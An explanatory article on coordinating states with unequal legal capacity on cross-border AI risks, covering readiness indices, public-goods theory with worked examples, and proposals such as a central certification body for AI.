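# Coordinating many states with unequal legal capacity on global AI risks

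## What states can and cannot do about AI risk

States try to manage the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) systems through treaties, declarations, institutions and national laws, which together make up the international governance of AI. A cross-border AI risk is a possible harm from an AI system to people outside the country that could have regulated its developer or operator. States differ widely in what they can do about such risks. Two disputes follow, over whether the risks call for a central international institution and over how unequal national capacity affects where money and expertise go.

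Suppose a company in the United States releases a chatbot, and within days fraudsters in a South-East Asian country use it to write convincing messages in the local language and take pensioners' savings. The national regulator has no staff who can test the model and no right to see the company's internal safety tests, and the company has no local office on which to serve an order. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) write that developers often design AI systems in a few northern jurisdictions and deploy them everywhere, while regulators elsewhere cannot evaluate a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time). They argue that this gap makes it harder for every country to detect, respond to and remedy harm.

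### Standing, law-making and enforcement

The regulator in the example lacks legal capacity, which means the power to join agreements, make rules and enforce them, and the staff, money and technical skill to do so. A state may have one of these powers without the others.

Standing is the ability to join an international agreement. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, on which AI developers depend, but it has no seat at the United Nations (UN) and has to find other ways to take part. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), Taiwan used a separate joint statement to endorse the principles of Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration led by the United States on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The European Union (EU) is not a state, but it makes AI law for its members and shares with them the power to conclude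 agreements. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica in its own name, alongside Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. Formal standing also helps a government less if it cannot staff the meetings. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that poorer states take part less fully when they must spread their resources over many institutions.

Almost every recognised state can pass a domestic law on AI, but how many have done so is hard to determine. The Inter-Parliamentary Union had observed parliamentary action on AI in 68 countries by May 2026, but its count includes inquiries, reports and working groups. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) groups jurisdictions by how binding their AI rules are. Five apply binding duties through secondary legislation or changes to existing laws, and four, including Singapore, rely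 on voluntary schemes alone. The benchmark covered only 14 jurisdictions in December 2025, and South Africa was the only African one.

The number of AI laws a state has passed can be a misleading measure of how much it regulates AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 25 AI-related laws to the United States between 2016 and 2025, 17 to South Korea and one to China, but warns that a single major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones. Such counts can also miss binding duties outside a dedicated AI statute, and Cullen International names China as the most extensive example of these. The United States has the highest count but no comprehensive federal AI law.

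The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* indexes 135 countries, with data up to September 2025. Of these, 73 (54%) had adopted a national AI policy or equivalent. Of 215 recent frameworks, 164 are non-binding, meaning they create no legal duties. The non-binding share is 78% in the Global South and 42% in the Global North.

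States run out of capacity soonest in enforcement. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases with an active framework, and in 45% in the Global South. African governments have implemented about a fifth of their frameworks on the ethics and sustainability of AI, compared with nearly two thirds of those on labour and skills. A plausible reason is that a ministry can run a training course with its existing staff, but would have to recruit people to supervise an AI developer.

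For frontier AI, enforcement also needs specialised testing. Several governments have set up public bodies called AI safety institutes. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains that these institutes test models, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses and develop national safety protocols. Counts of such institutes, and of designated AI regulators, are scarcer than counts of laws, but individual cases show what they involve. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to evaluate models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most of these developers are based in the US. A regulator in South-East Asia would have to negotiate the same access from abroad, with far less to offer in return.

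### A readiness index and its limits

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators for the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights. They grouped the indicators into 14 dimensions and six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The United States came first with 88.36 points out of 100, followed by France with 80.81 and the United Kingdom with 77.75. Regional averages fall steeply, from 81.51 in North America and 64.42 in Western Europe to 35.20 in Latin America and the Caribbean, which ranked seventh of nine regions.

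The index measures how far a government can harness AI for the public's benefit, so computing infrastructure, a mature AI industry and digital public services raise a country's score. None of these enables a regulator to stop a harmful system from abroad. The policy pillar has a different problem because it rewards a clear national vision, resources assigned to it and international cooperation. Egypt earned a perfect 100 on this pillar and an overall score of 57.5, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*.

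China's position is also uncertain. It ranks eighth, but Iida and colleagues think this rank understates its abilities, because outsiders can see little of what its government does and its technology sector runs largely apart from Western platforms. The 2025 edition also has a broader scope than earlier ones, which looked only at AI in public services, so China's climb from 23rd place in 2024 may be partly due to the new method.

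### Capacity and political will

Political will is a government's readiness to use the capacity it has, even when it loses something by doing so. No index measures it directly. The Global Index on Responsible AI, a comparison of 135 countries by the Global Center on AI Governance, is a rough guide because it grades the laws, policies and practical steps that governments have adopted to protect human rights. It also grades civil society engagement and enabling conditions, so its scores do not separate will from capacity. Even so, the two rankings differ sharply.

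| Country | Readiness rank, of 195 | Responsible AI score, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 53.34 |
| France | 2 | 70.32 |
| China | 8 | 43.58 |
| Canada | 12 | 55.17 |
| Brazil | 22 | 63.3 |
| Chile | 50 | 61.91 |
| Uruguay | 55 | 56.99 |
| Nigeria | 70 | 45.93 |

Chile and Uruguay score higher than the United States on responsible AI, and Nigeria scores higher than China. Capacity and will can vary independently, so there are four kinds of state: those with both, those with only capacity, those with only will, and those with neither.

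South Korea finalised its AI Framework Act in January 2025. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* describes the act as strengthening transparency and safety requirements. The German research institute GIGA counts South Korea, Japan, Germany and France among the more cautious regulators. Japan fits that group poorly, since IAPP classes its May 2025 law as light-touch.

The United States has ample capacity to bind developers but little will to do so at the federal level. An executive order of June 2026 invites them to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note. Individual US states have been more willing to legislate. Stanford HAI counts 150 AI-related laws that state legislatures passed in 2025. One of them, California's SB 53, requires large developers to disclose their safety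 protocols.

Nigeria's political will to govern AI appears to exceed its capacity to do so. It has the highest responsible-AI score in Africa but ranks 70th for readiness. The Global Center on AI Governance found that across the continent, only 21% of the policy areas covered by government frameworks had legally enforceable ones.

Uganda may belong to the group with little of either. It is not among the six African countries that score above the global average of about 35, and the Global Center on AI Governance reports documented cases there of AI that poses an unacceptable risk. This evidence is thin, and it is hard to assign any country to this group with confidence, because a government that has never been able to test a model has not had to decide whether to do so.

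A state's will to regulate AI can also change while its capacity to do so stays the same. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although its institutions had lost none of their powers. But in 2025 the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and China finalised mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content. Takshashila's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that every major power chose innovation over accountability that year.

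This distinction matters for policy because money and training could help Nigeria enforce rules it already wants, but would do little to sway a government that has the experts and prefers not to regulate.

### The UN's count of 2024

A widely used figure on participation comes from UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body sampled seven initiatives outside the UN:

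- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, found that 118 countries were parties to none of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and that seven countries were parties to all of them. The other 75 of the UN's 193 members were therefore parties to at least one. The 118 were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 states in the Western European and other group were parties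 to at least one.

The choice of initiatives shaped the result. One was a G7 statement that only G7 members could join, so only they could score seven out of seven, and all of them did. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence left out regional initiatives, the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by the UN's cultural agency UNESCO, and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. It also did not count a country as taking part merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union. Some of the 118 countries were absent because nobody had invited them, so the figure is good evidence of exclusion but weak evidence about legal capacity.

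The figure is also out of date, though World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still gave the matching figure of seven countries in the present tense in October 2025. The Council of Europe's convention has moved beyond its drafting group. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) reported 41 endorsements, and Uruguay became the first Latin American signatory in 2025. In June 2026 the United States and 34 others signed a joint statement on AI opportunities. In July all 193 UN members had a place at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, and later that month 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Far fewer states now lack any forum, but a place at the Geneva talks gives a regulator no new power over a foreign developer.

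### One body or many

The UN's scientific panel on AI found that more than 40 types of AI governance instrument exist, most of them voluntary and concentrated at the company level, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

Cihon and colleagues define three terms that recur in this debate. Centralisation places governance of an issue under a single umbrella body. The degree varies by issue, as the World Trade Organization covers most of trade policy, while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment. Fragmentation is a patchwork of international organisations that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. A regime complex is a network of at least three international regimes on one issue, with overlapping members and no single body above them. The regimes' rules may conflict. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged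 the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, although these gases strongly warm the climate.

Proposals for governing cross-border AI risk fall into four broad positions. Some people want one international institution to coordinate or oversee the response. Others prefer many overlapping bodies and consider consolidation premature, a view set out in Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*. A third group would work through the few frontier states, those in which companies develop frontier AI. These are chiefly the United States and China, which together hold about nine tenths of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. A fourth group, including Bąk and colleagues, would build national capacity first, so that regulators, judges and auditors in every country can apply whatever rules states agree on.

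## How unequal capacity distorts spending on shared risks

Protection against a cross-border AI risk can benefit countries that did nothing to provide it. If a British institute finds that a model helps people make a pathogen, and the developer then fixes the fault, people in Paraguay are safer even though Paraguay paid nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a global public good, because no country can exclude others from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such goods with satellite networks, whose owners can exclude users, and with ocean fish stocks, which people can use up.

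Every country can save money by leaving the cost of a public good to others, which economists call free riding. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains why free riding is harder to stop between states than within one. A national government can tax its citizens and order factories to cut pollution, but no world government can compel states, so their agreements have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member finds the agreement worth keeping. Barrett adds that differences among countries make public goods easier to supply, partly because a country with a lot at stake may pay for the good by itself. Whether this helps depends on how the efforts of separate states combine.

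### How contributions combine

Traditional theory simply added the contributions together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Let xA, xB and xC stand for the efforts of three states, and G for the level of protection that all of them receive:

- summation: G = xA + xB + xC, so every unit of effort counts equally
- weakest-link: G = min(xA, xB, xC), so the smallest contribution sets the level
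- best-shot: G = max(xA, xB, xC), so the largest contribution sets the level

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* devotes a chapter to each rule, and Anomaly's (2009) review of the book goes through the examples. Slowing climate change depends on total emissions, so it can succeed without Monaco, which emits very little. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link task because the disease can survive in a single country that fails to vaccinate. A missile system for diverting an asteroid is a best-shot good because one country could build it and protect everyone.

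Hirshleifer found that states undersupply a weakest-link good less, and a best-shot good more, than a good that depends on the sum of their contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, a state that holds back also lowers its own protection, and no other state can make up the difference. Under the best-shot rule, it can hold back and hope that another state acts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction in the laboratory and found strong support for it. But Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer, in *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games*, found that participants in a weakest-link game match the lowest contribution among the others, so one participant who gives little can lead everyone else to give less.

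### An example with three states

Suppose states A, B and C value each unit of protection at $8 million, $5 million and $1 million respectively. A unit of effort costs any of them $4 million, and none can supply more than 10 units. C's low figure may reflect poverty rather than indifference, because it measures what the government would pay, and a poor government has more urgent expenses.

Under summation, A makes a net gain of 4 on each unit it supplies and B gains 1, so both supply their full 10. C would lose 3 on each unit, so it supplies nothing. The three states therefore supply 20 units in total, but the efficient total is 30, because each unit costs 4 and is worth 14 to them together. The missing 10 units would have cost 40 and brought benefits of 140. This is a serious loss, but A and B still provide two thirds of the efficient total without any treaty or payment.

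Under the best-shot rule, 10 units from one state protect all three, so a second state that also supplies 10 wastes the 40 it spends. A and B would each do the work alone if they had to, but each would rather leave it to the other, since A gains 40 by doing the work itself and 80 if B does it. Both may therefore act, or both may wait. C's weakness makes no difference, and A and B mainly need to agree on who acts. The undersupply that Hirshleifer described appears when the stakes are lower. If A and B each valued a unit at 3, neither would pay 4 for it, although it would be worth 7 to the three states together.

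Under the weakest-link rule, C's refusal leaves protection at zero, so A and B have no reason to supply anything. If A spent 40 at home anyway, it would gain no protection. Yet one more unit from all three states would cost 12 in total and be worth 14. A can secure C's contribution by paying it 3 per unit. A and B then each have a net gain of 1 per unit (8 − 4 − 3 for A and 5 − 4 for B), while C breaks even (1 − 4 + 3). For the full 10 units, A pays C 30, which achieves protection that A could not get by spending more at home.

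Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, reach a similar result in a general model. Similar states need no agreement to supply a weakest-link good, but unequal states do, and their agreement fails unless some of them pay others. With payments, inequality may even help cooperation, as Barrett's remark suggests. In an earlier version, Caparrós and Finus (2016) give measures against money laundering as a prime example of the weakest-link rule.

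Rich states can have selfish reasons to fund protection in poor ones. In a model with one rich and one poor country, Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, assume that each would like to spend a share α of its wealth on protection. Without aid, the best outcome the two can reach is a level of protection equal to α times the poor country's wealth, so the rich country gains no protection by growing richer. It benefits from giving the poor country money when that country holds less than α/(1 + α) of their joint wealth, which is one third if α is one half.

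### Lack of skill and lack of will

So far, C could do the work for 4, and the cost was its only obstacle. The table shows what happens under the weakest-link rule if C also lacks the skill, or if A has its own reason to refuse.

| Case | Cost of one unit from all three | Joint value | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C does its own work at 4 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| C lacks skill, so its cost is 9 | 17 | 14 | −3 |
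| Shared inspectors do C's work at 4 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| A also forgoes an advantage worth 20 | 32 | 14 | −18 |

Money from A and B does not make up for C's lack of skill, because C would need 8 per unit to break even and they can spare only 5 (4 from A and 1 from B). Inspectors who serve several countries, as in aviation, could do C's work for 4 per unit, which would restore the gain of 2. If C paid the 1 that protection is worth to it, A and B would have to cover only the remaining 3.

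Lei and colleagues compared money with help in kind in an experiment with 140 students in New Zealand. In each pair, one student played a rich country and the other a poor one for 30 rounds. The rich player could give money, which the poor player was free to keep, or contribute directly to the poor player's side of the public good. Gifts of money led to more protection when the rich player started with 6.25 units of wealth and the poor player with 3.75. Help in kind worked better when they started with 8.25 and 1.75. Given a choice, rich players preferred help in kind in both situations, even though it was not always in their interest.

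This evidence supports shared inspectors only indirectly, because the players differed in wealth but not in skill. Lei and colleagues also warn that their design does not capture the complexities of international politics. But governments have used the same approach in real emergencies. In 2003 the United States sent medical teams to Asia to help control SARS, which put trained people in place faster than a grant to hire them could have.

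State A poses a different problem if it has to give up commercial or military advantage, for example if it is a frontier state whose companies would have to delay a profitable model. With 20 at stake per unit, A loses 16 by taking part, even before it pays C anything. B has a surplus of only 1 to offer, and C has none. Even if B and C could give A the full 6 that protection is worth to them and still meet their own costs, A would refuse. Training and inspectors wouldn't help either, because A already knows how to do the work.

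A's position could change if it came to see the danger as greater, but the three states would gain jointly only if A valued a unit of protection at more than 26, over three times the original figure. A penalty of more than 16 per unit could also make A comply. Anomaly credits the success of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer partly to its trade sanctions, which took effect once enough countries had signed. But B and C may be unable to impose such a penalty on A, because they depend on it for chips and AI services.

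The figure of 32 also holds only if nobody gains what A gives up. Military advantage is partly relative, so a rival may gain much of it. If B gained the full 20, the joint cost would fall back to 12 and a bargain would be possible in principle. But B would have to compensate A, and few governments would pay a military rival to slow down. A more plausible bargain is for both to accept the same limit, so that neither falls behind the other. Barrett discusses mutual restraint in a separate chapter from the three rules.

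Weak capacity and weak political will therefore need different remedies. Aid to C does not overcome A's refusal, and pressuring C is futile if C has nobody who can do the work.

### Whether aid rewards feigned incapacity

If aid goes to states that cannot comply, some may pretend that they cannot. In the original weakest-link example, C needs 3 in aid per unit. It could claim that its cost is 6 instead of 4, collect the 5 that A and B can spare, and keep a profit of 2, which is the whole joint gain. B supplies its share unaided, but it may also plead difficulty once it sees A paying C. After paying C, A has a gain of only 1 left, so any larger claim from B would end the arrangement. Aid can also discourage a government from training its own inspectors if success would end the aid.

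The size of the joint gain limits such bluffing. If C claimed a cost of 9 and demanded 8, A and B would walk away, and C would get nothing. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"* also gives some formal support for expecting honesty. It analyzes weakest-link goods when participants know only their own costs. Even the best equilibrium in the paper is inefficient, but full and honest disclosure can be an equilibrium when communication is unlimited. A likely reason is that participants who exaggerate their costs persuade the others to contribute less, and so receive less protection themselves. Aid weakens this restraint because participants can get more money by exaggerating their costs.

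Donors can meet the objection by changing the form of help. If shared inspectors do C's work, C has little cash to divert, and A learns what the work really costs. Where A gives money, it can pay for each unit of effort after an outsider has checked it. Some governments would refuse foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, so refusal would not prove that a state was bluffing. States that rely on shared inspectors may still be tempted to neglect local training, so donors would have to make training part of the agreement.

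Real incapacity is also common enough that donors should not assume fraud. Heather Baser concluded in 2006, in another chapter of the International Task Force's volume, that most developing countries could neither take full part in negotiations on global public goods nor implement the results. A donor that refused all help for fear of bluffing would avoid overpaying for a weakest-link good, but the good would not be provided at all.

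### Which rule fits which AI task

AI safety covers many tasks, and they do not all follow the same rule.

| Task | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best-shot | Everyone can use a method that one laboratory discovers |
| Model testing | Best-shot, if testers share results | One thorough test can reveal a flaw that affects all users |
| Securing model weights | Weakest-link among those who hold copies | A thief needs only one copy |
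| Incident reporting | Summation | Each report adds to the common picture |
| Limits on dangerous development | Weakest-link among states able to do it | One state that goes ahead can expose the rest |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it with enough computing power. Securing them therefore resembles the polio case, but with far fewer links. A country with no copy of the weights cannot leak them, so training its officials to guard them would achieve little. When a developer opens a data centre abroad and stores a copy there, the host country becomes another link, and its police and security services matter to everyone, however few AI developers it has.

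Testing is harder to classify. If one institute tests whether a model helps users attack a power grid, a second institute that repeats the test may add little beyond a check for mistakes. But a tester in London or San Francisco may miss a fraud that works only in Khmer or Tagalog, so tests in different languages add up. Safety research is also hard to classify, because a breakthrough follows the best-shot rule, while the many small findings that lead up to it accumulate.

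A single report of a new kind of failure may be enough to warn everyone, so incident reporting is closer to a best-shot good. If the only government that knows about the failure keeps silent, reports from other governments cannot make up for it. For limits on dangerous development, it is unclear which states count as links in the chain. A state without advanced chips is not a link today, but it could become one if the necessary compute became cheap or a developer moved there. These limits also fit Barrett's separate category of mutual restraint, because they require states to refrain from an activity rather than produce something.

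Blomquist and colleagues classify the field somewhat differently. They place safety standards under summation, since developers may otherwise move to countries with lighter rules. Their best-shot examples are formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and methods for making models robust. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI. Those jurisdictions are a much larger group than the holders of model weights, so applying the rule to them would justify aid to far more countries. The rule fits them only if unsafe deployment in one country regularly harms people in others.

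In slides for the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2023), the economist Todd Sandler lists eight ways contributions can combine. They include "weaker link", under which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help, and "threshold", under which contributions have no effect until they reach a certain total. Many AI tasks probably fit these intermediate rules better. Securing model weights is one example, since a thief has fewer chances to steal them if two of three data centres are well guarded, even if the third is not.

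The classification also changes which spending counts as wasteful. If three rich countries each fund the same test while a data centre holding a copy of the model's weights goes unguarded, they have overspent on a best-shot task and underspent on a weakest-link one. Each government may still prefer to fund the test, because it can hire its own citizens and show voters an institute at home.

### Arguments over calling AI safety a public good

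In September 2024, AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called for AI safety to be recognized as a global public good because the risks are global. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes their statement. Six months later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper by Blomquist and colleagues, which examines the idea without recommending a policy. Its 16 authors include researchers from Chinese and British universities.

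They support the label by arguing that markets will supply too little safety, because a developer pays for safety measures itself but cannot capture the benefit to everyone else. This gives governments a reason to fund and coordinate safety work. Knowledge from safety research also spreads easily, partly because researchers in the field tend to publish openly. A powerful state may find some safety work worth funding whatever others do, as A and B do in the summation example. Blomquist and colleagues caution that great powers acting separately may also intensify the race between them.

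People who use the label "public good" disagree about what the good is. The Venice group mainly means technical safety measures and ways to verify them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed in the same month, refers to shared scientific understanding. A Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024 treats the ability to govern AI as the public good. The definition affects who should receive money, because any country can use a testing protocol once somebody has written it, but each country needs its own ability to govern AI.

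Blomquist and colleagues give much weight to the objection that safety research overlaps with capability research. Research that makes a model easier to understand or more reliable can also make it more powerful, and a government may not want to share that with a rival. They identify work that states can share with less risk, such as testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Alignment research, which tries to make systems act as people intend, is harder to separate from capability research. Companies can exploit this overlap by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety work. A duty to share results might also lead them to invest less.

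Some inputs to AI safety work are not public goods. A specialist who works for one institute cannot work full time for another, and computing power used for one test is unavailable for another. Weak states can therefore have free access to published safety research but lack the people and machines to apply it.

Developing countries have a further reason for suspicion. Blomquist and colleagues note that appeals to a common good can lead to equal duties for states that contributed very unequally to the problem. In climate negotiations, poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries, and in response the UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". A government that wants AI for its hospitals may similarly fear that safety requirements will hold it back, especially if it did not help write them.

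The label can also be applied too broadly. Anomaly criticises Barrett for extending it to human rights and to bans on genetic enhancement, because people disagree about whether these are benefits. He would reserve it for outcomes that people value whatever their moral commitments. Protection from an AI-assisted pandemic clearly meets this test. Blomquist and colleagues also include bias and privacy violations under AI safety, but governments disagree sharply about what those terms require. There may be good reasons to regulate both, but they would have to come from outside the theory of public goods.

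Accountability is a more practical concern. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the companies and states that build the most capable systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, which keep it clear who is responsible for each measure, and then extending them. Nuclear safety developed this way. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led first to changes in the United States, which later contributed to international standards.

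## The case for one central institution

Supporters of a central institution doubt that separate national rules will together provide reliable protection. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) predicts that country-by-country regulation will be too weak in some places and inconsistent in others. Governments that want to attract AI companies may relax their rules, and their neighbours may then do the same. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training one, so anyone who buys, copies or steals a frontier model can use it in countries that could not have built it.

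Supporters of a central institution argue that weak states would gain the most from it because they can neither test models nor attend every forum. A central body could set one minimum standard, employ experts for many countries to share, and send help where it would reduce the danger most. Trager and colleagues suggest that the body could also track where specialised AI chips are and who owns them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material. Its staff could then identify data centres that need better protection.

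Several governments have taken up the idea. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), it also asks governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The 22 signatories include the leaders of Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The call is not binding, and governments would still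 have to negotiate the thresholds.

### Political power and the cost of taking part

Cihon and colleagues find two arguments that clearly favour centralisation. The first is political power. Governments and rival organisations find it harder to ignore a single body that has authority over the rules on an issue. Their example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rule that a member must treat all other members equally has become the basis of world trade. The WTO also influences negotiations it does not run, because drafters of environmental treaties often avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

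Environmental policy has no such institution. When two environmental treaties overlap, the UN Environment Programme cannot overrule either one. This helps explain why the Montreal Protocol conflicted with climate policy over hydrofluorocarbons for so long. AI treaties could conflict in the same way. One might require developers to publish security flaws quickly, while another forbids them from revealing how a model can help make a pathogen. A central body could decide which rule applies when a flaw falls under both.

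The trade example may overstate what centralisation achieves. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the WTO and the international financial institutions had the express support of the United States, and may only have formalised state power. An AI body that began without that support would have less influence. The WTO has also discouraged the use of trade sanctions in environmental treaties, although such sanctions helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. A dominant AI institution could similarly discourage other organisations from using an effective measure.

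The other argument is that a single institution would be more efficient and easier for poor countries to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements have produced "treaty congestion", in which each agreement brings its own meetings, reports and secretariat. Suppose a poor country has three officials for AI policy, and each international body takes up three months of one official's time a year. Six bodies would take up 18 months, or half the team's time, while a rich country with 60 officials would spend 2.5% of its team's time on them. If a single body with a wider agenda took up six months, the poor country would save 12 months of work a year. Separate bodies also each have to hire machine-learning specialists, who are scarce and expensive.

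Having many forums can also favour powerful states because they can move a negotiation to the forum that suits them. When the UN's trade and development body tried to take up intellectual property, developed states pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing states. A single AI body would make such moves harder. But the WTO is itself a central body, and developed states got their way there, so centralisation protects weak states only if the central body's voting rules protect them.

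Cihon and colleagues do not recommend centralisation outright. They warn that central bodies are slow to set up and that strict rules may deter members, and they think a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than companies or models. It would work in five steps:

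1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, which excludes systems that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.
2. Each state writes the standards into national law and makes a regulator responsible for them.
3. The IAIO checks the law and the state's ability to enforce it, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting AI chips and models to those states.
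5. In a stricter version, a state must adopt these trade restrictions itself to obtain a certificate.

The standards could require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold regulators would have to adjust as algorithms improved. Companies would need one if they trained models with more than a set amount of computing power, and data centres would need one if they had more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed AI companies.

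Step 5 addresses free riding on enforcement. Punishing a violator burdens the states that do it, so each state has a reason to leave it to others. Under the stricter version of the IAIO, a member that kept trading with a violator would put its own certificate at risk. Members would therefore enforce the rules by default and would have to act together to avoid it.

National regulators would still inspect companies. Trager and colleagues prefer this because frontier states are reluctant to admit international inspectors, who could learn technical secrets and pass them to rival states. But the IAIO would then learn about the most dangerous projects mainly from governments that benefit from those projects.

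The design borrows from international audits of aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues support it with a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. But states may attach trade measures mainly to issues on which they already agree, so the measures may not fully explain why those treaties worked. AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft or a ship. A customs officer cannot tell whether a furniture maker used an uncertified AI model to design a chair, and anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights.

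### A weak state, an unwilling state and a frontier state

Suppose Nigeria wants to join, and a company opens a data centre with 3,000 AI chips in Lagos. The government has nobody who can check what the company's customers train there. Under the proposal, it could ask the IAIO to monitor the company. The IAIO's inspectors would do the technical work, while Nigeria kept the power to impose fines or withdraw the licence. Nigeria would save the cost of setting up an inspection agency, updating it as standards changed and protecting its data from theft. Outside inspection may also be more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency to a lift company that makes regular inspections, and remarked that people might have less trust in a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift.

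Nigeria would therefore have the shared inspectors that made C's contribution feasible in the three-state example, but they would not speed up its courts. Trager and colleagues require a credible link between the IAIO's monitoring and national enforcement, so a country could receive thorough inspection reports and still fail certification because nobody acted on them.

A rich state with good regulators and lax rules would weigh the commercial value of those rules against the foreign markets it could lose. Suppose its lax rules are worth $3 billion a year to its AI industry, which also earns $1 billion a year in each of ten foreign markets. If two of those countries join the IAIO and close their markets to it, the state loses $2 billion and still has reason to stay out. If four join, it loses $4 billion and does better to comply. The scheme therefore puts the least pressure on such states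 at the start, and its founders need a large share of the world market between them. An export ban on chips would add to the pressure if the countries that make them took part.

If the United States stayed out, certification would put much less pressure on it than on other non-members, because members depend on American AI services and chips. Under the stricter version, each member would still have to ban American models or lose its certificate. Trager and colleagues recognise that if a few key markets left, they could cause more to follow, and the agreement would then fall back to its weaker version or collapse.

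Supporters of a central institution expect frontier states to join because these states want safe AI and access to world markets. Companies may support the rules too, since an accident in one country could turn the public against AI everywhere. But in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said that the US government completely rejected global oversight of AI, according to Origo's *ENSZ főtitkár* (2026). A frontier state that joined could also exempt a project from the standards by putting it under military control.

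### A scientific body, an inspectorate and a worldwide halt

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. The table compares certification with three other designs that would make very different demands on weak states.

| Design | What a weak state would have to do | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Pass and enforce licensing laws, and perhaps restrict trade with outsiders | Access to markets and, on request, inspectors |
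| Scientific body | Put forward experts and make use of the findings | Shared evidence about risks |
| Inspectorate | Declare any large data centres and admit inspectors | Independent information about AI that others build |
| Worldwide halt | Control advanced chips on its territory and forgo new frontier AI | Protection from the most dangerous systems |

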